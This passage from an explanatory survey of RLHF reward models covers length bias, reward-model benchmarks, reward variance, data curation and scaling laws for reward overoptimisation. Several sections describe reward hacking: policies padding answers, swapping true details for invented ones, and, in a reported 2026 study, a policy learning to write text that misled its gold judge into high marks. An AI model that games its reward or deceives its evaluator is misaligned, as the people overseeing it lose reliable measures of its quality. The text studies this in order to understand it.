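- RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, so nobody had to compare them.

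In all three cases the reward rose and the outputs got longer. To separate the two effects, the team sorted outputs from before and after training into length ranges 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each range. Differences in length can explain very little of a gain within a range.

| Data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share of gain not due to length |
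|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the team tripled the KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the share rose to 15%, though of a much smaller gain. Stack may depend less on length because its answers were already near the maximum length.

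The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward for WebGPT is 0.5 for an answer of 78 tokens and 1 at the target of 156 tokens, and it falls for longer answers. Language models compared each policy's outputs with those of the starting model. They preferred the policies trained on a reward model 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, and the policies trained only on length 56%, 59% and 64% of the time.

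The judges may have liked long answers, which would explain some of the result but not all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the reference model, so the policy had to add more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

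As far as these judges could tell, the learned reward models were hardly more useful than counting tokens. The models were small by current standards, but the experiment shows that a policy can outperform the model it started from without having learned much about what people value.

### How length gets into the score

The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Any feature that helps predict the winner, for whatever reason, lowers the loss. If a reward model could detect only which answer was longer, the best fit would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher on WebGPT and 0.54 points higher on RLCD.

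A labeller may choose the longer answer because it contains more useful facts. But length is much easier to detect than useful facts, and when the two usually occur together, a reward model can predict most choices from length. The policy can then get the same reward by writing more without adding any facts.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each comparison over several passes through the training data. For most comparisons it stayed near zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. In most comparisons with large gaps, the longer answer had won. When a reward model scored the losing answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. A few easy comparisons may therefore have had a disproportionate influence. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

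### Attempts to separate length from quality

One remedy is to balance the data. The team removed comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. The results varied widely:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The original reward model had apparently learned little apart from length.
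- On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the judges preferred the ordinary PPO policy.

Another remedy added artificial comparisons in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt. Length barely helps identify which answer belongs to the prompt, so the reward model has to use the content. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy. The policies still wrote longer answers than the starting model on all three datasets.

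Changing the policy's training was less successful. A stronger KL penalty or a deduction for long answers usually gave shorter outputs than ordinary PPO, but the outputs were always longer than before training and had lower rewards. Training with the deduction failed on two of the three datasets. It is unclear how much of the length effect a developer should remove, since people often want more detail.

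Presentation can mislead a reward model in the same way. RM-Bench, one of the harder tests used for HelpSteer3, pairs answers that differ slightly in content and controls their style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that INF-ORM, an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, chose the correct answer 80% of the time when the styles matched, but only 54% when the wrong answer had the better style. For an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 72% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

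### A harder test of accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark used for HelpSteer2, made such tests public for chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used in RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a more difficult successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are real requests to chatbots that had not been published before, which makes it less likely that a reward model has seen them in training. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The prompts cover six areas:

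- Factuality (475 prompts). Some of the wrong answers come from models that the team had instructed to make subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- Precise instructions (160). A program checks constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Mathematics (183). The team checked every example by hand.
- Safety (450). The reward model has to recognise when an assistant should comply with a request and when it should refuse.
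- Focus (495). The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt and so miss the point.
- Ties (102). These prompts have several correct answers.

In the last area, a prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one. The gap in score between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Otherwise, training might do more to push a policy towards always saying "red" than to discourage it from saying "brown".

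Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Precise instructions were especially difficult, and most of the leading models chose the correct response to them less than half the time.

### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n, they generated 16 answers per prompt with Tülu 3 8B, a language model that had so far gone through only supervised fine-tuning. They used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87.

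The team had chosen a fairly weak generator because stronger models got more of the 16 answers right, which made the choice of reward model matter less.

The team trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so its figures can be compared only with one another.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
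|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tülu 3 8B, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| From Tülu 3 8B, low-scoring controls trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| From Tülu 3 8B, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But when used as the target for PPO, it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, while a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

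Lineage, meaning the model the reward model started from, mattered more. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model but went through different later training, and that difference removed most of the benefit. A weaker KL penalty did not fully restore it. The prompts in the reward model's training data also mattered, though less.

The experiment doesn't establish why lineage has this effect. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to outputs from their own base model or its relatives, but they did not show that this bias causes the lineage effect. They advise developers to use the method behind a high-scoring reward model on their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

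Among the matching reward models, a higher benchmark score brought no further gain from PPO. The policies also did about as well as a model that scored 60.3 after being trained directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best output. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences, because it makes an output more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can therefore improve very slowly even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

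Suppose that a policy writes each of the outputs A, B and C a third of the time and almost never writes D. In true quality, A is best, followed by B, C and D. Two reward models, both on a scale from −1 to 1, give these scores:

| Output | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The first reward model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the second puts C above B and gets five right. But A is only 0.02 points above the policy's average under the first and 0.5 points above it under the second, so the initial push towards A is 25 times as strong under the second. If A, B and C are equally spaced in true quality, the gold reward at first rises about 12 times as fast. The second model's mistake still does harm, because the policy moves away from B while C, which is worse, keeps its share of the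 policy's outputs.

Almost all of the first reward model's score range lies between D and the other outputs, which doesn't help a policy that no longer writes D. Razin and colleagues measure the useful differences by reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score. In the example, reward variance is about 0.0003 for the first reward model and 0.17 for the second.

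They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate one gives a high enough score to one good output. Their third result is that the best reward model can differ between policies, because the variance depends on the outputs each policy produces. The second and third proofs assume a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each output separately.

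Experiments with language models of up to 3 billion parameters support the argument. In the main experiment, another reward model supplied the gold reward, and the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each of seven rewards: five fitted reward models, the gold reward itself, and a version of the gold reward with the same ranking but smaller differences. That version was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on several less accurate reward models. For the first few passes through the prompts, one fitted reward model even did better than the gold reward itself.

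After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations exclude the gold reward itself and rest on only six reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With fitted reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In another test, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce a matching gain in gold reward.

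### Accuracy on whose outputs?

While a policy is being trained, the reward model scores only what that policy writes, but benchmarks usually contain text from other models. To measure the effect of this difference, Razin and colleagues varied the share of the reward model's training comparisons that came from the policy's own outputs. They took the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses.

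| Comparisons from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback outputs would rank these three reward models in exactly the wrong order for this policy. The reward models that were accurate only on other models' outputs trained the policy poorly, and the policy tended to raise its score under them without a matching gain in gold reward. These figures describe the policy before training.

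### Curating 26 million comparisons

The Skywork team tried to improve open reward models with better data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these included prompts or responses written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable.

In the first stage, people and language models relabelled fewer than a million comparisons over eight rounds. The people could use search engines, language models and tools that run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model mainly on the language models' labels and tested it on the labels that people had checked. They then looked for new comparisons similar to those the reward model had got wrong. Language models labelled these after seeing up to eight similar examples with human-checked labels. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week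 for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

In the second stage, which was automated, the team fitted another reward model to only the human-checked labels and used it to filter the remaining comparisons. They kept a comparison if its original label agreed with this reward model and with either the main reward model or the language models. About 26 million comparisons remained after both stages.

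The team trained eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows four of the seven benchmarks, including one based on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The last row gives the combined judgments of the language models that helped with the labelling.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | User votes | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of all seven |
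|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 76.5 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 84.1 | 77.3 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Several language models as judges | 83.2 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 |

On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer had the better style, the 8B model chose the correct answer 86.5% of the time, so the new data reduced style bias but did not remove it.

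The quality of the comparisons mattered more than their number. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial data hardly changed the average score, whereas about 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the previous best open reward model. Human judgement also mattered. After eight rounds in an earlier version of the project, the full method averaged 83.0, compared with 74.5 when language models and a reward model did the filtering alone. Annotators raised the average by only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two responses, but by 3.2 points when they also had written criteria, search engines and language models to help them.

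The curation also affected whose preferences counted. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that annotators could not decide. Annotators followed criteria written for each comparison rather than their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. A reward model can therefore score very well on such benchmarks and still have the problems with pooling described in the previous section.

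The new reward models also improved policies. On four chat benchmarks, a Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 34.4 with the older 27B Skywork reward model and to 40.9 with the new 8B one. Their scores on the first RewardBench, 94.3 and 96.4 respectively, would not have predicted such a difference.

The same 8B reward model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also raised the score of a policy in the unrelated Qwen family from 40.0 to 52.3, so a shared lineage is not always necessary. It is unclear when lineage matters, because the two projects used different training data and tests, and *RewardBench 2* measured skills such as mathematics as well as chat.

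### Judges, AI labels and automatic checks

By 2026, scalar reward models, which output a single number, were one of several sources of reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, points out that an ordinary language model can also serve as a reward model by writing a judgement. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code.

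Written judgements are most useful when it takes work to check whether an answer is correct. On the programming tasks in JudgeBench, o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, chose the correct answer every time at its highest setting, while the 8B Skywork model was correct 78.6% of the time. On knowledge questions, however, the Skywork model led by 76.6% to 67.5%. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, it was about level with the language models as a group. A scalar model also takes much less computation to run, because it reads an output once and writes nothing.

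A judge's ratings can also be too coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate each of four answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating. Razin and colleagues' argument implies that a policy learns nothing from the differences between outputs with equal ratings. Asking the judge to pick a winner avoids this problem but doesn't produce a separate score for each answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges with and without written guidance on how to evaluate, has them pick the best of four answers and leaves out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which doesn't fit that format.

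Automatic checks don't favour long or well-presented answers unless someone writes them to. But they too can fail to produce useful differences between answers' scores. If a policy solves a problem with probability p and gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Developers still need a reward model or a judge for qualities such as tone.

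AI-generated labels can replace people's comparisons without changing the rest of the pipeline, since a scalar reward model can learn from either. The Skywork team tested several labelling methods against its human-checked labels. Language models alone agreed with those labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. People working without language models reached 81% and 76%, and language models guided by human-checked examples reached 93% and 84%. The comparison may favour the guided models because people had used language models when making the human-checked labels.

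The team concluded that fully automatic labelling was not yet good enough. They had mostly used models from 2024 and 2025 and could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset, so newer models may do better.

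## Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated human

Labels from a model cost little, so they are useful for measurement as well as training. To find the point at which further optimisation makes outputs worse, researchers need to measure the gold reward at many levels of optimisation. With human judges, each measurement takes many new comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

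### The set-up

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's, with 6 billion parameters, and in this experiment its scores counted as the truth by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy from the GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same kinds of prompts.
2. The gold reward model scored both responses, and the team marked the one with the higher score as the winner. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team set aside 10,000 for testing.
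3. The team fitted proxy reward models to the other 90,000 comparisons. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
4. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters against one frozen proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both the proxy and the gold score.

The policies never received the gold score. The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. Except in one experiment, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on each step slowed the policies' drift from the starting model.

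### Two laws for the gold reward

With both methods, the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. For each method, the team found a formula that fits the gold reward well. Both formulas use a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The square root is convenient because doubling a small change in the policy roughly quadruples the KL divergence, and so roughly doubles d.

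- Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural. The team fitted a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The table shows both calculations for a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are illustrative values, not measurements.

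| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 (peak) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −0.98 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | −4.00 | 1.23 |

With these values, best-of-n would do best with about 6 samples and lose all of its gain by about 150 samples. The reinforcement learning curve is much flatter around its peak and would return to zero only at 55 nats. The values in the two columns don't show which method is better, because a and b differ between the methods in practice.

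The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried a similar formula with a finite slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

### A prediction made in advance

The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the gold reward stayed close to the predicted curve. This is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was easier, because the team had already seen complete runs when they chose it. They fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest.

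These distances come from the expression given earlier, KL = log n − (n−1)/n. To derive it, place every output on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lands below a point u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the best-of-n outputs:

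log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n−1)/n

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the full integral.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose that a policy answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the reward model prefers "yes". However many samples the program draws, it can at most answer "yes" every time, which is 0.69 nats from the original policy, but the expression keeps growing with n. The expression is accurate when the n samples rarely include the same output twice, as with long responses and a moderate n. Some prompts in the 60,000-sample test may have produced repeated short answers, in which case the true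 distances were a little smaller than the reported ones.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same a for all sizes, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because b appears inside an exponential, a modest fall in b moves the peak a long way. In the illustrative example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the highest gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with size.

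More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, beyond which larger reward models generally improved faster. With less data, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, which gives an average loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes through the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. The team found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

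Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The 6B policy started with better outputs than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

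The KL penalty acted like early stopping. The team trained policies with different penalties and compared them at the same distance from the starting model. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward. It also made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which a developer could achieve by ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

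Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain. This is partly because a policy can change its wording in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. A safe number of nats for one method therefore can't be used to set a limit for the other. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

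### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law takes its name from Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds in 2018, and Gao and colleagues use their scheme to interpret the curves:

- Regressional. The proxy is the gold reward plus noise, so choosing outputs with high proxy scores partly means choosing outputs with lucky noise.
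- Extremal. Optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. Longer answers may be better up to a certain length, for example, but not beyond it.
- Causal. A feature accompanies quality without producing it, as length often does.
- Adversarial. The policy actively manipulates the proxy. The team thought that their models were too weak for this and warned that the laws might break down for models that could do it.

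Gao et al. expect causal errors to look much like regressional ones in these experiments. They suggest that noise explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy from the start, and that extremal errors are mainly responsible for the coefficient b and the gold reward's eventual fall.

### Why independent noise cannot explain the fall

Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with the gold reward. If both follow normal distributions, the average gold reward among outputs with proxy score c is

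average gold + (c − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the gold reward from the proxy. In general, this slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy. Since the noise is independent, the covariance is just the variance of the gold reward, and the variance of the proxy is the sum of the two variances.

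If the averages are zero, the gold variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, the fraction is two-thirds. Outputs with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold reward of 2, and outputs with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 4. If the noise variance is 9 instead, the fraction falls to a tenth and the averages fall to 0.3 and 0.6. More noise makes each gain smaller, but the fraction stays positive, so a higher proxy score always goes with a higher average gold reward.

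Gao and colleagues prove this for a normally distributed gold reward and independent noise that is either normal or confined to a very narrow range. The formula is approximate in the second case. Noise with large, rare errors can behave differently. The gold reward fell in the experiments, so either the noise did not meet these conditions or another kind of error caused the fall.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

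The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation, called the proxy compression hypothesis. People judge an answer by many features, such as whether it is true, safe and suitably worded. A reward model reduces all of them to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever answers reach a high score most easily, changing its answers in ways the score cannot register.

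For example, suppose that a reward model gives one point for each supporting detail but can't distinguish true details from invented ones. In gold reward, a true detail is worth 1 and an invented one −1. If the policy can find only four true details but can easily invent six, it can raise its score from 4 to 6 by replacing the true details with invented ones, and the gold reward drops from 4 to −6. The reward model's error depends on what the policy writes, so it is not independent noise and the variance formula doesn't apply.

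The hypothesis combines this loss of information with strong optimisation, which exploits the loss, and mutual adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator change in response to each other and may settle on shared blind spots. The 2022 experiment provides little evidence about mutual adaptation, because its reward models were frozen. It also provides little evidence about the effects of reducing many human aims to one score, because its gold reward was already a single number. The proxies fell short of the gold model because they were smaller and had learned from a limited set of comparisons.

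In their discussion of language models, Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis by reinterpreting earlier results rather than running a new test. They attribute the fall in gold reward to the combined effect of padding, flattery and invented reasoning, but Gao and colleagues did not measure which features of the outputs changed. The survey also calls an eventual fall "a structural guarantee", but curves fitted in one set-up can't support a claim that strong. As stated, the hypothesis doesn't predict where the peak will be, and for a frozen reward model it is hard to distinguish from extremal Goodhart. A more direct test would keep the amount of optimisation constant and vary which features the reward model can detect.

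### What the simulated human leaves out

No person judged the outputs, so the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold reward model, not the gap between the gold reward model and what people want. One published example shows the second gap. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples it was an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

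The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors. If both overrate the same answers, the gold reward keeps rising after people would see a decline, so the peak may come earlier with human judges than in the simulation.

The response with the higher gold score always won, however small the difference, which made the labels more consistent than those of real labellers, who often disagree. The team had also tried drawing the winner at random, weighted by the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

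All the published curves come from one set-up, with InstructGPT's prompts and GPT-3 models, though the team mentions visually similar results on WebGPT. In other projects, the gold reward is also likely to peak and then fall, but developers can't assume it will peak at the same number of nats.

### Later tests of the laws

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's choices between the policy's answers and those in the dataset used in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a curve with a squared KL term. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate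 but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of data, for which the 2022 experiment had yielded no clean formula. Their theory starts from a simple limit. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others. The best a policy can do with it is to pick the best of those responses that suit the current prompt. If gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best of N responses exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations. A policy restricted to K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together these give

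greatest possible gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. The formula limits how much a policy can gain but doesn't describe how the gold reward falls when a developer optimises further.

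To test the predicted effect of data, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. Between those two sizes, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels contained no noise. It accounted for about 95 to 96% when the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them.

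The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M. The evidence for growth with the square root of log M is weaker, because a line in log M fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The team selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. They also had no human labels, a main limitation shared with the original experiment.

### Reward models that write out judgements

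A judge that reasons in writing before giving a verdict usually predicts the gold labels better than one that answers immediately. In 2026, two groups tested whether such a judge is also a better training target, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted a 32B gold judge to votes on Reddit stories and used its labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During DPO training, these judges chose between new stories from the policy. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict peaked higher when scored by the gold judge. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The policies trained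 with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60.

In a separate test with 4B reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Policy size mattered more than in the 2022 experiment. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 4B policy's gold rating peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy's around step 130. These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL divergence, so they do not directly contradict the earlier finding.

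The evidence against reasoning itself is weak. The team trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the others to imitate the correct verdicts, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same type. Another language model compared the best stories from two settings and preferred those from the model trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 pairs, which is no clear advantage.

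*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing, as the gold judge for general requests. Judges without reasoning led to overoptimisation at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones delayed the fall in the gold score and generally gave higher peaks, as larger reward models had in 2022. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising throughout the run.

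Those judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies were overoptimised again. For the 4B judge, leaving out imitation lowered agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so judges with similar agreement scores led to very different outcomes. The reasoning judges in the creative writing study had also learned by reinforcement learning, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

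Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies. The policy did not answer the requests well, but it had learned to write text that misled the gold judge into giving high marks. It also scored highly on a public benchmark that used a different model as judge. This behaviour resembles the adversarial overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had left for future research. Once a policy has learned to fool the gold judge, the gold score no longer falls, so it cannot be used to measure overoptimisation.

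## Refreshing, averaging or removing the reward model

Anthropic refitted its reward model about once a week to keep it current as the policy changed. Other developers average several reward models, or train the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Researchers have tested all three remedies with simulated human judges like those in the previous section.

### The predicted gain from refreshing

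Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate what refreshing is worth. Suppose that a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and that developers fit a new reward model before each round. Every round covers d/k, so it adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Over k rounds this comes to

gold reward = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The first part is what a single run over the same distance would give, and refreshing adds b d log k.

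With the illustrative values used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 ends past the peak with a gold reward of about 1.2. Splitting the run into four rounds, each covering a distance of 1 and adding 1 point, gives a total of 4. The gain of about 2.8 is 0.5 × 4 × log 4.

The formula is optimistic. It assumes that a and b stay constant, meaning that the policy improves as easily in the fourth round as in the first, and that each new reward model is as reliable on the latest outputs as the first one was on the original outputs. It also assumes that distances add up. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, four rounds of 1 nat each would have to take the policy 16 nats from the starting model. If the rounds partly undid one another, the policy would end up closer to the starting model than that.

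Because the law's slope is infinite near zero, the predicted gold reward also rises without limit as the same distance is divided into shorter rounds. With a hundred rounds, it would be 10.4. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short, but they did not test where. Even under their assumptions, refreshing reduces only the damage measured by b, and noise in the reward model still lowers a as much as before.

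### Four rounds with new reward models

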